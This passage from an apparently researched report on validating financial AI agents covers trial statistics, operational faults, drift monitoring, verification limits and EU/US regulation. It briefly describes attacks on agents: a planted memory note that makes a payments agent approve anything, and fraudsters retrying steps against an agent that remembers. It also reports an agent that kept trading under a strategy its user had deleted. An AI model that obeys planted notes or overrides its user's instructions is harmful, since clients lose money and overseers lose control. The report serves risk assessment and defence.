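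Barton and colleagues describe their record as six months long, but the two platforms traded for only about 90 days in total, with a gap of more than two months between them. DX Terminal Pro was a deliberately harsh game in which each trade cost 2.3% in fees and the rules periodically eliminated the weakest coin, so its losses are a poor guide to ordinary markets. Fees alone don't explain DXAP's losses, since its agents would have lost $148,000 without them. Over four days in August, DXAP's agents closed 41% of their trades at a profit, compared with 50% for retail traders on the same exchange. The retail sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so those traders may have been better than average.

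Contests with real money are better known than any of these studies. In Alpha Arena, which nof1 started in 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, the exchange DXAP also uses. Barton and colleagues note that such contests publish profits and losses without the records of prompts, settings and order handling that could explain them. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* reports a similar comparison in currency markets, where agents built on Qwen, Kimi and Seed led after six weeks.

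These rankings may reflect very little about the models. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions.

### How little a short trial proves about returns

Suppose a strategy earns an average of μ a year above the risk-free rate, with a volatility of σ. After T years, the standard error of its average return is σ / √T. The t-statistic, which measures how many standard errors the average is from zero, is therefore about:

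t = μ / (σ / √T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. The t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 takes about four years to reach 2, and one with a true ratio of 0.5 takes about sixteen.

Even these figures are optimistic, because a strategy's returns during a trial may be better or worse than its long-run average. After four years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has only about an even chance of having a t-statistic above 2. It needs about eight years for an 80% chance, and a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 32.

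| Length of trial | Expected t-statistic if the true Sharpe ratio is 1 | Observed Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 trading days | 0.17 | 12 |
| 50 trading days | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Six months | 0.71 | 2.8 |
| One year | 1 | 2 |
| Four years | 2 | 1 |

The highest Sharpe ratio in US shares in LiveTradeBench was 2.64, from GPT-4.1. Over 50 days this gives a t-statistic of about 1.2, which is too low to rule out luck, especially for the best of 21 models. In Agent Market Arena, one agent reached a ratio of 6.47 on Tesla, with a t-statistic of about 2.6. But the agent had mostly held the share while it was rising fast, and simply holding Tesla gave a ratio of 6.00 and a t-statistic of about 2.4.

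If agents could advance just by making money, many bad ones would pass. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of −1 loses in the long run, but it has about a one-in-three chance of beating Treasury bills over 50 trading days. A good strategy with a ratio of 1 has the same chance of falling behind them.

Measuring returns every minute instead of every day does not make the estimate of an agent's performance more precise, because the average return per period shrinks along with the period. Running the same agent many times doesn't help either if the copies trade on the same days. Across a set of Wang's backtests, each about a year long, the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide. Testers can narrow that interval by adding more years to a backtest, but they can run a live trial only once.

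Extra agents can add little evidence to a trial when they hold the same shares. Many of the 200 accounts in the October trial held semiconductor shares. Together, the accounts lost $111,947 on those shares and gained $122,403 on energy shares. A better week for semiconductors could have made many of the same agents look skilled. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, so the 6,400 closed positions they analysed contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

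A firm can learn faster when it compares an agent with a close benchmark. The portfolio agent is supposed to follow a target mix, so the broker can subtract the return on that mix from the agent's return each day. If the difference has a volatility of only 1% a year, a shortfall of 2% a year produces a t-statistic of 2 after a year. This comparison would reveal an agent that wastes the client's money on needless trades, but proving a small advantage would still take far too long.

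### Faults that a short trial can reveal

Operational faults take much less time to find, because each order can reveal one. If a fault affects one order in 100, it has about a 95% chance of appearing within 300 orders. If 1,000 orders go through without a fault, the broker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. These figures assume that faults occur independently and that conditions stay the same. A fault that occurs only when a company splits its shares will not appear in a trial without a share split.

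DXAP's record contains no reliable evidence that any group of its agents could make money, yet it revealed several clear faults:

| What Barton and colleagues found | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions lacked the protective order that should have limited their losses, because of an error in a quota | The agent could make a sensible plan and still leave the client exposed |
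| One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited it three weeks later | The user's change did not take effect |
| Median leverage was 5 times in calm and volatile markets alike | The agents did not reduce borrowing when prices became more dangerous |
| Agents chose an asset just inside a displayed list of top gainers 1.75 times as often as one just outside it | The layout of a screen was steering investment decisions |

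Someone who checked only the account balances would have missed most of these, so the broker has to compare the agent's execution trace with the exchange's records.

The third fault also shows why a firm should repeat the trial after a repair. Before a trade, some agents stated how large a price move would make the exchange close the position. The exchange closed 5.8% of these agents' positions, compared with 1.2% for agents that did not make the statement. Barton and colleagues think the agents that made it were the more aggressive ones. Making the statement did not change how much the agents borrowed, so a program that limits leverage in volatile markets would be a safer repair.

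Short trials can also detect herding, which the simulated markets in the previous section could only suggest. In the October trial, all 50 agents running on Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chip manufacturer TSMC, and 46 did so on the first day. Five agents that could not communicate with any other agent bought at the same price in the same second. Excluding the index fund, the portfolios of two DeepSeek agents overlapped by an average of 14% in the isolated group and 30% to 40% in the groups that could communicate.

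Each combination of model and communication method was tested on only one group, so chance events within a group may explain part of the difference. Paper orders also do not move prices, so the trial could not show how much damage the agents would have done by selling together. But a broker that saw this much overlap among its clients' accounts would know within days that it needed a limit on combined orders.

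### The FCA's AI Live Testing

In AI Live Testing, firms try out AI systems with tailored guidance from the FCA and its technical partner, the testing company Advai. The guidance covers evaluation, risk management and live monitoring, but the FCA does not certify the systems. According to Retail Banker International (2026), the trials take place in a controlled live setting with real customers. A separate FCA programme, the Supercharged Sandbox, serves firms that are still experimenting.

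The details below come from Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* and the FCA's *FCA announces second cohort for AI Live Testing* (2026).

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |
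| Uses | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints, help with spending and saving | Payments by agents, support for investment decisions, credit score insights, anti-money-laundering and identity checks |

The second group's tests run until the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the closest thing to published findings is a set of examples of good and poor practice from October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the 20 case studies in the set draw on live testing, supervision, the sandbox and other work, so they do not measure how the trials went.

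Some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve a use of AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Others released tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and staff then had no clear way to report a problem. One firm did better by testing AI-written replies to complaints on a sample of consumers before using them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

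It is still difficult to set the criteria for moving from one step to the next. In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents asked whether a system needed 90% or 95% accuracy, and whether it had to match a person or do much better. They also warned that a model can behave very differently in use than in tests. Of the 67 respondents, 52 were firms and organisations that the FCA does not regulate, including consultancies and AI specialists. Some of them could profit from more testing, so their enthusiasm for the scheme is weaker evidence than the difficulties they describe.

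### Whether a live trial is already deployment

On one view, a trial with real money is already deployment, so its results cannot count as evidence gathered before deployment. A client who loses $5,000 to a faulty agent loses the money whether the firm calls the exercise a trial or a release. Calling it a trial might also encourage a firm to accept weaker safeguards than it would for a full release.

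Defenders of live trials reply that the firm caps the exposure and the clients agree to take part. In the broker's plan, 50 clients put in at most $20,000 each, or $1,000,000 in total. If the broker went straight from paper trading to 50,000 clients, a fault could affect a thousand times as many people. The cap protects clients only if a program outside the agent enforces it. No such program enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit.

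Consent is a weaker protection. The owners of the DX Terminal Pro accounts chose to take part, but they may not have expected that only about one in six would make a profit. Other people affected by a trial may never have agreed to it, such as someone waiting for a payment that an agent wrongly blocks. A bank also cannot ask suspected money launderers to join a trial without revealing that it suspects them, so shadow running, with an investigator still making every decision, suits money laundering investigations better.

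The objection applies to the step that uses real money, but not to paper trading, or to shadow running as long as staff do not act on the agent's proposals. Before the first real order, the broker should have finished its sandbox tests, tested the pre-trade check and decided who can stop the agent. But the objection is a poor reason to skip the small allocation, because any agent that goes into use must have a first day with real money, and the broker can choose how much to risk that day.

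The broker also has to decide who pays for losses during the trial. Terms that place all of the risk on clients are hard to defend, because clients in a trial take a risk partly to give the broker information. It would be fairer for clients to bear ordinary market losses and for the broker to cover losses caused by faults, such as the agent sending an order twice. The broker can afford this far more easily with only 50 accounts than after a full release.

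## Why evidence about a learning system goes out of date

Every test or trial described so far records how an agent behaved up to a certain day, but the broker needs to know how it will behave afterwards. Simple statistics give a useful answer if the agent and its surroundings never change. That answer depends on several assumptions, and a learning system can break all of them.

### What a clean record proves about a fixed system

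Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, which is the rule behind the earlier estimate for a live trial of 1,000 orders:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that their patients faced no risk of it.

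| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 963 | 0.31% | 31 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

An agent that passed all 963 cases in FinVault, the set of hostile tests described earlier, could therefore still fail about 30 times in 10,000 actions. That figure is optimistic because the cases are not independent. FinVault tries eight techniques on each vulnerability, and if all eight always succeeded or failed together, the attacks would amount to 107 independent trials and the bound would be 2.8%, or about 280 failures in 10,000 actions.

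To show that an agent fails less than once in a million orders, the broker needs about three million trials without a failure, which takes 300 days at 10,000 orders a day. If one trial fails, the broker needs about 4.7 million trials in total. Littlewood and Strigini had already argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the usual methods, including testing, cannot demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that some critical software needs.

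Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean record should change a tester's mind. If a model produces harmful output either 1% or 0.5% of the time, a record of 520 clean trials multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record multiplies the odds by only 1.3, because a model with either rate would probably pass. Clean tests are therefore much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones, and in finance the rare failures may be the most expensive.

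### How the record loses its value

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that nothing important changes afterwards. Four kinds of change break these assumptions:

| What changes | Assumption that no longer holds |
|---|---|
| Conditions differ from those in the tests (distribution shift) | The agent meets the same mix of situations in use as in testing |
| The supplier updates the model | The agent in use is the one the firm tested |
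| The agent's memory grows | The chance of failure does not depend on what happened earlier |
| The market responds to the agent | The agent's actions do not affect the situations it will meet |

Researchers have done little work on whether evidence about a learning system stays valid over time. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, only 14 dealt with this question, while 105 dealt with agents' behaviour.

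Distribution shift can make a bound wrong even if the agent never learns anything, because its overall failure rate is an average over situations:

failure rate = sum of (share of each situation × failure rate in that situation)

Suppose the portfolio agent fails on 0.05% of orders in calm markets and 4% in falling ones. If 1% of the test orders come from falling markets, the overall failure rate is 0.09%, and the agent has about a 42% chance of passing all 963 trials. In a crash, half of its orders might come from falling markets. The failure rate would then be about 2%, more than six times the bound of 0.31%, even though the agent had not changed.

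Only about ten of the 963 trials came from falling markets, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that such bounds do not establish robustness to distribution shift. The broker can test each situation separately, but 300 trials without a failure in each of 20 situations means 6,000 trials, and these will not cover situations that nobody thought of.

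Strictly speaking, a supplier's update resets the count of clean trials to zero. Much of the old behaviour will usually carry over, but the firm cannot know how much without testing the new version. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, point out that logs stop representing a system if somebody changes the model behind a fixed name without declaring it. An update can also improve a model on average but make it worse at the broker's task. Ordinary updates deserve serious attention because changes to IT systems were the largest source of IT incidents at UK financial firms, according to 2018 FCA figures cited in the Bank of England staff paper.

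Memory makes the result of one action depend on earlier ones. Suppose a fraudster needs a payments agent to approve four steps: changing the customer's phone number, adding a payee, raising the payment limit and releasing the money. Each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of success. If every refusal sends the fraudster back to the start, the chance of completing all four steps within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If the agent remembers the steps it has already approved, the fraudster can retry the refused step without repeating the earlier ones, and the chance is about 1.8%.

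In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what a clean record proves when failure erases an agent's progress and when the agent keeps it. In the tests of dangerous abilities they study, a tester starts an agent at each milestone of a forbidden task and checks whether it can get past. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If each failure erases all progress, the tester can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the tester can be equally confident of that 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

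Both results require the chance of success at each milestone to stay below a limit after every possible history, not just on average. Suppose 1% of accounts contain a planted note that makes the agent approve anything. A tester who tries two steps separately, each on a randomly chosen account, will see each succeed 1% of the time. If the steps were independent, a fraudster would get through both on one account once in 10,000 tries, but the note raises this to once in 100. Tests that always begin with an empty memory would miss the note.

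### When the market responds to the agent

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour in response to it. This argument, the Lucas critique, also applies to trading agents. Suppose a small company's shares have usually recovered by the afternoon after falling in the morning. A broker backtests an agent that buys after each morning fall, then releases it to trade for 50,000 clients. Other traders notice and buy just before it does, so the price recovers before the agent's orders arrive. The backtest was correct about the past, but the pattern disappeared once the agent began trading on it.

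Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for a forecast that affects what it forecasts. Suppose bad news alone lowers a share price by 1%, and the agent sells more when it predicts a larger fall:

actual fall = 1% + 0.5 × predicted fall

Suppose a price would fall by 1% without an agent's trades, and the agent's selling adds 0.5 times the fall it predicts. The agent learned from data that did not include its own trades, so it predicts a fall of 1%. It sells, and the price falls by 1.5%. After retraining on this result, it predicts 1.5%, and the price falls by 1.75%. The forecast and the actual fall eventually settle at 2%. A validator would see the errors shrink with each retraining and might take this as good news, even though the agent's own selling causes half of the final 2% fall. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the forecasts would keep growing, and the first four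 would be 1%, 2.2%, 3.6% and 5.4%.

Decisions about customers can create a similar loop. If an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts wrongly closes one, the bank may record the payment as legitimate. A model retrained on these records learns to close more alerts like it, and its measured accuracy stays high because the records contain the same mistake. Money launderers who notice which payments get through can then send more of them.

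Other firms' agents may also be learning, as the traders in the collusion experiments did. A firm that validates its agent against last year's competitors has no evidence about how the agent will perform against competitors that have since adapted to it.

### What no checking program can decide

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, argues that there is no general way to prove in advance that an agent will behave well whatever it learns. Such a proof might have let a firm avoid this problem.

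Jilk treats an agent as a rule that chooses each action from the full history of its inputs and past actions. A standard of behaviour is a set of acceptable histories, and an agent meets it if its next action after any acceptable history always leads to another acceptable history. Jilk assumes that an acceptable action is always available and that at least one history is unacceptable. He proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent meets the standard. The proof uses Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a general program for deciding any non-trivial question about what other programs compute.

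No program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break its exposure limit. Suppose a checking program could. For any program X, we could build an agent that runs one step of X each day, places no orders until X finishes, and then places an order that breaks the limit. This agent breaks the limit if and only if X eventually finishes, so the checking program could determine whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

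Jilk also argues that the standard may be impossible to check. If an agent can write new programs that act on their own, the standard has to cover everything those programs might do, which raises the same problem again. A broker would face this difficulty if its agent could write and release its own trading algorithms.

Jilk's argument about outcomes is more important for finance. People care about the results of an agent's actions, but to guarantee good results a firm would need a complete and accurate model of the world, including the people in it, and no such model exists. Some designers avoid this problem by proving that the agent's planner always chooses a good plan. Jilk replies that this verifies only the agent's intentions. An agent might correctly plan to "reduce the client's risk" and then buy an unsuitable fund because it misunderstood what the fund holds.

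### How much a proof about a restricted system answers

The theorem rules out a checking program that works for every agent, but it allows proofs about particular agents. Jilk notes that an agent that never acts is easy to verify. A proof about an agent that learns is much harder because it has to cover every history the agent could learn from. Developers also have to redo the proof each time they change the code.

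Jilk describes a less demanding alternative, a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes and allows only acceptable ones. Developers can verify this program once, and the proof remains valid whatever the agent learns. The broker's pre-trade check is one such program.

The proof of the exposure limit can still go out of date if the firm changes what the agent can do. Suppose the broker lets the agent trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares later at a set price. Selling an option priced at $1,000 today can expose the client to a much larger loss. The check would still calculate the old formula correctly, but that formula counts only shares and open buy orders, so it would no longer measure the client's exposure. The proof also depends on the agent being unable to alter the check.

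If a firm can calculate from its own records whether a rule has been met, a separate check almost completely resolves the problem that Jilk's theorem raises. Jilk aimed his argument at claims of certainty about general AI, and he accepts that limited methods can be useful in narrow, regulated domains.

His argument about outcomes still applies despite the check. Nothing the broker installs can guarantee that the retired client will have enough money in two years, because that depends on market prices. No human adviser can guarantee it either, so this is a weak objection to using an agent. The broker can reasonably settle for a high probability of a good outcome, but it has to estimate that probability from tests, so it still needs ways to keep its evidence current.

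### Freezing the agent and capping its losses

The simplest remedy is to stop the agent from learning. The firm keeps the same version of the model, turns off retraining and clears the agent's memory after each task. The agent in use is then the same as the one the firm tested, apart from any changes outside the firm's control.

A firm that freezes its agent misses improvements and security fixes, and the supplier may eventually withdraw the old version. An agent with no memory also does not retain a client's preferences, such as not wanting tobacco companies. The broker can reduce this problem by storing them in a form that the client can read but the agent cannot edit.

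A frozen agent still faces distribution shift, and the market still responds to what the agent does. Freezing a fraud-detection agent may make it easier to beat, because criminals have longer to study the same system.

Limits enforced outside the agent work whether or not it learns. Suppose a payments agent passed 963 trials, which gives the bank an upper bound of about 30 wrong payments in 10,000. With a cap of $500 per payment, those 30 would cost at most $15,000. If an update then made every payment wrong, each would still cost at most $500, but all 10,000 could cost $5 million. The bank therefore also needs a cap on the daily total, such as $50,000. Staff will have to handle legitimate payments that the caps block, and the agent can still make bad choices within the caps.

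### Watching for drift

Monitoring can reveal that an agent has started to fail more often. If a firm repeats an ordinary significance test every day, however, chance alone will eventually set off an alarm. A sequential test allows for repeated checks. One common version, the cumulative sum test, keeps a score that starts at zero and changes after each action that the firm checks:

after a fault, add ln(q / p₀)

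after a correct action, add ln((1 − q) / (1 − p₀))

if the score falls below zero, set it to zero

raise an alarm when the score reaches ln(A)

Here p₀ is the acceptable fault rate, q is the higher rate the firm wants to detect, and A controls how often false alarms occur. If the true rate is p₀ and faults are independent, a false alarm will take at least A actions to occur, on average.

Take p₀ = 0.3%, q = 3% and A = 10,000. Each fault adds 2.30 to the score, each correct action subtracts 0.027, and the alarm goes off at 9.21. Five faults within about 85 actions are enough. The table shows roughly how long the test takes when the firm sets q to the new rate:

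| Fault rate rises from 0.3% to | Average number of checked actions before the alarm | Faults in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 220 | 7 |
| 1% | 1,800 | 18 |
| 0.6% | 7,900 | 48 |

A large deterioration shows up quickly, but a doubling of the fault rate could go unnoticed for weeks at a small firm. These figures include only actions that somebody has checked, so if staff review one order in 50, the agent will place about 50 times as many orders before the alarm goes off. Lowering A speeds up detection but produces more false alarms, and staff who get too many may start to ignore them, as Knight's staff ignored the emails about Power Peg.

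The test also works only if the firm can recognise a fault soon after it happens. A broker can see within seconds that an order went through at the wrong price, but it may not learn for years that a portfolio was unsuitable. In the meantime, it can watch for warning signs, such as more volatile prices or a rise in unfamiliar requests. These signs show that conditions have changed, but the agent may be handling the new conditions well.

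Monitoring is particularly important against an attacker who waits until the firm has approved an agent. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) tested a monitor that could permanently withdraw approval. The monitor cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks against an attacker who could see its rule and current score. The system also carried out fewer tasks because it stopped once the monitor withdrew approval.

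### When to validate again

A firm can decide in advance which events will require new tests. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it issued with two other US agencies in April 2026, recommends monitoring models for the effects of changes in products, clients, data and market conditions. It excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope, but the same events matter for an agent. The broker might use these triggers:

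| Trigger | How the broker finds out | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | A notice, or different answers to a fixed set of cases | Sandbox tests, then a small live trial |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | The broker's own approval process | The proof of the pre-trade check, and hostile tests of the new action |
| Prices become more volatile than in any earlier test | Daily market data | Tests in similar conditions, with less authority until they finish |
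| Combined orders exceed the largest simulated size | Order records | The simulated market |
| The drift test raises an alarm | The monitoring system | A review of recent execution traces, then the tests that cover the fault |

The broker can run the same 200 cases every night to catch an unannounced update. If an update changes the agent's decision in 2% of situations, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 decisions will change. A language model may give different answers even without an update, so the broker first has to measure how much the agent's decisions normally vary from night to night.

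If the broker needs 6,000 sandbox trials and the supplier updates its model every month, repeating them all after each update takes 72,000 trials a year. Zhao and colleagues offer a way to reuse some of the old evidence. The firm gives the new model the recorded inputs from earlier runs and compares its actions with the old model's. If the new model acts the same way throughout a run, the old result still applies. If it acts differently at some step, the firm restores the system to its state just before that step and runs only the rest from there.

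Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on a different kind of change. They wanted to know how much harm agents doing tasks on a computer would cause if a program refused risky actions and let the agents try again. A log of 7,200 runs could not answer this for either of two versions of the program, because it contained no refusals and so did not show how the agents would react to one. Rerunning only the affected runs from saved states led to the same decisions as full live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. This saving does not count the work of collecting the log, and the researchers chose afterwards how large a live test to compare against.

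The method requires much more detailed records than most firms probably keep, including every input, the random seeds and the state of the system at each step a firm might need to rerun. It also assumes that the update changes nothing else. Recorded prices cannot show how other traders would respond to the new model's orders.

### Changes approved in advance

If every update needs a full new approval, a firm may keep using an old agent with known faults because replacing it takes too long. Medical-device regulators have faced the same problem with AI that improves after release. In the United States, a device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could bring. Once the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Mirto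 and colleagues note that the agency's guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices is final, while its broader guidance on managing these devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

A broker could write a similar plan for its portfolio agent. The plan might allow a newer version of the same model if that version places no forbidden orders in 3,000 sandbox trials, keeps the share of money in stocks within two percentage points of the approved version's share on 95% of recorded days, and starts with 1% of clients. A new type of investment, any borrowing or a higher exposure limit would fall outside the plan and need full validation.

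Small changes can add up under such a plan. If each of ten updates raises the share of money in stocks by 1.5 percentage points, each is within two points of the previous version, but together they raise the share by 15 points. So the broker has to compare every update with the version it originally approved. It also needs fresh test cases, because engineers who adjust each update until it passes the same 3,000 cases may produce an agent that does well on little else.

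Writing the plan takes a lot of work before release, some of it on changes that will never happen. The plan also works only if the firm can test a change before it reaches customers. The maker of a medical device usually controls its own software, but a broker that uses a hosted model may discover an update only after the agent has traded with it. The broker would therefore need a contract that guarantees notice of updates and access to the old version until its tests are finished. Even that would not help with an agent whose memory changes after every conversation. The broker would have to approve in advance what the memory may contain and which decisions it may affect, and have a program reject any entry outside those limits.

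## What supervisors expect before release

The tests a firm must run before releasing a financial AI agent depend on what the agent does and where, because no single law governs its release. A broker's portfolio agent and a bank's credit agent can fall under different rules even if both use the same language model.

Some of these rules are binding, and a regulator can penalise a firm for breaking them even if nobody has lost money. Others are guidance, which describes practices a supervisor considers sound. A firm can legally depart from guidance, but the supervisor may ask why, and may see the departure as a sign that the firm has neglected a broader duty to manage its risks. The most detailed duties in trading are binding and older than today's agents, while almost everything supervisors issued about agents in banking in 2026 is guidance.

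### Trading algorithms in the EU

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. The definition does not depend on the technology, so it would include the portfolio agent if an EU investment firm used it. The firm would then have to follow Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018.

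Before the firm deploys an algorithm or substantially updates it, the firm must have a clear method for developing and testing it. Somebody whom senior management has designated must authorise the release. The method has to ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the trading venue's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The regulation also sets more specific duties:

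| Duty | What it would mean for the portfolio agent |
|---|---|
| Conformance test | Confirm that the agent's orders work correctly with the exchange's own systems |
| Separate test environment | Test the agent away from the systems that handle real orders |
| Limits set before deployment | Cap the number of different shares it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of exchanges it uses |
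| Pre-trade controls | Reject orders whose price, value or volume is outside set limits |
| Kill function | Cancel all of its unfilled orders at once |
| Yearly stress test | Run the trading systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |

The limits set before deployment resemble the first step of a staged release, though the regulation does not specify when a firm may raise them.

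Most of these duties apply well to an agent because they concern the software around the language model. The duty to prevent unintended behaviour is much harder to apply. The regulation sets no number of tests and no acceptable failure rate, so a firm with 300 clean trials and a firm with 3,000 could both claim to have met the duty. A firm also has to judge what counts as a substantial update. A new tool for trading options surely counts, but it is less clear whether a supplier's small change to the model or growth in the agent's memory does.

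The main testing duties do not apply to an agent that only recommends trades for a person to place. This exemption is sensible if the person really considers each trade, but not if an adviser approves 200 of them in a morning.

### The US market access rule

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or give their customers access to one. It regulates the controls around a trading system but leaves the system's development largely to the broker.

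The broker's controls must enforce the credit, capital, price and size limits described earlier. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders for securities that the customer or the broker is not allowed to trade. For example, if the portfolio agent sends the same order twice after a time-out, the duplicate check should stop the second one. Where appropriate, the broker should also set narrower limits, such as limits for a single sector or security.

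The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a limited exception for customers that are registered brokers. It may buy the software, but the vendor must not be able to change the limits, and the agent should not be able to either. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

The rule does not require a broker to show that a trading strategy is sound. The retired client's unsuitable portfolio would not breach any of the limits. Other US laws require brokers and advisers to act in the client's interest when they recommend investments, but these laws do not prescribe tests for an agent. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, issued guidance in 2015 recommending that firms test trading algorithms before using them.

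### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that score companies' credit or detect financial fraud. Trading and payments are also not on its list of high-risk uses, so the Act's duties for high-risk systems would not apply to the portfolio agent.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit agent on a supplier's language model would therefore probably be the agent's provider, even though it did not train the model.

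The provider must test the system before release, using metrics and thresholds that it chose in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't set the numbers, so a bank might decide, for instance, that the agent may refuse at most 5% of past applicants who went on to repay. The Act also sets requirements for data quality, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, record-keeping and human oversight.

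The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, checking its documentation and quality management against these requirements. For credit scoring, it does this itself. It signs a declaration that the system conforms, adds the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database. A false declaration is illegal, but nobody independent has to review the tests before the system is used on loan applicants.

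Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider described it in advance and the first assessment covered it. This resembles the American change plans for medical devices and has the same weakness when a supplier updates a model without notice.

The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank can release a credit agent without a conformity assessment, although data protection and consumer credit law still apply. The Act's transitional rule also exempts systems already in use on the start date until their design changes significantly. This could encourage a bank to release an agent early and then avoid significant design changes, even when the agent needs improvement.

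### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

For 15 years, US banks validated their models under guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance is known as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It called for validators who were independent of a model's developers and competent to challenge them. They would check whether the theory behind the model was sound, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it in use.

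This works well for a credit scorecard, but a language model has no comparable theory to examine, so a validator has to rely much more on outcomes and monitoring.

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance still covers soundness, outcomes and monitoring, but lets each bank fit its practices to its own risks. It should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it.

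The agencies excluded this kind of AI because they consider it too new and fast-changing. SR 26-2 also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank ran the portfolio agent, the guidance would cover neither of the agent's main parts, because the language model is agentic AI and the pre-trade check only does arithmetic. The guidance would still cover a conventional scoring model that a credit agent uses as a tool.

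An opinion article in American Banker welcomes the removal of a framework that did not fit language models but criticises the agencies for not replacing it. It predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and monitors its agents, on general grounds of safety and soundness. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be a rule even though it was labelled guidance. The office made that finding under a law on submitting rules to Congress, so the finding did not make the guidance enforceable. It does suggest that "only guidance" can be a misleading description of a document that examiners used for 15 years.

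### The OCC's four tiers

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its bank examiners review generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" there, in line with a presidential executive order. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because an agent mostly changes risks that banks already manage, such as credit losses and breaches of consumer law.

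The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the four tiers that follow from this:

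| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some autonomy; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or finances | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, releasing fraud holds, market access |
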